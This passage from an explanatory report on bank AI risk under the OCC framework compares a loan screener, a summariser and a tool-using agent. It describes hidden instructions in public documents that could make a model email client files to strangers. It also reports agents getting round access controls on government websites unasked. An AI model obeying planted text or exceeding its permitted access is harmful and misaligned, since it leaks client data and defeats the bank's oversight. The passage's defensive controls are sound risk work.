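| Actions without approval | Rejects applicants | None | Changes records and contacts clients |
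| Main harm | Unfair refusals that are hard to detect | Errors in an analyst's work | Leaked data, false messages and altered records |
| If the supplier replaces or withdraws it | Little immediate effect, because the bank has a copy | Rerun test documents or use another model | Retest every permission; some work may stop |
| Closest OCC tier | 1 | 4 | 2, or 1 if it can also make payments |

A hidden instruction in a public document is now much more dangerous, because it can make the model email client files to a stranger. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted most of Gray Swan's attacks, failed to block a few, and an attacker can plant many documents. Switching to a weaker model would not solve the problem, because many open-weight models are easier to trick.

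Frontier status made little difference while the summariser could only return text, but it matters a great deal once the model has logins and tools, because its skill then becomes a risk in its own right. OpenAI's agents got round access controls on government websites while looking for data, although nobody had asked them to break in. A frontier model with a similar tendency, working inside a bank's network, might get into files the bank never meant it to access. The old loan screener could not do this even with the same connections.

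According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need further review before it becomes "customer-facing or decision-relevant". The bank in this example should carry out that review before connecting the model to anything. It could start with read-only access to a few folders and require a person to approve every outgoing message. It could also use one copy of the model to read public documents, without access to client data, and another for internal files. Text passed from the first copy to the second could still contain a hidden instruction, so the second copy should not be able to send files outside the bank by itself.

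The bank also needs a quick way to shut the model off, and records of what it did to compare with what it was permitted to do. Under the OCC's framework, examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For instance, they could find a failure if the summariser opened the payroll folder to answer a question about a client, even if it answered correctly.

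If the supplier released a new version, the bank would have to reassess the model. The new version might summarise better and resist more hidden instructions, but it might also be better at bypassing the bank's restrictions. The bank should test it in an isolated copy of its systems before giving it the old version's logins. If the supplier withdrew the model instead, another company's model might write equally good summaries, but the bank would have to test how that model used its access to files and email before switching to it.
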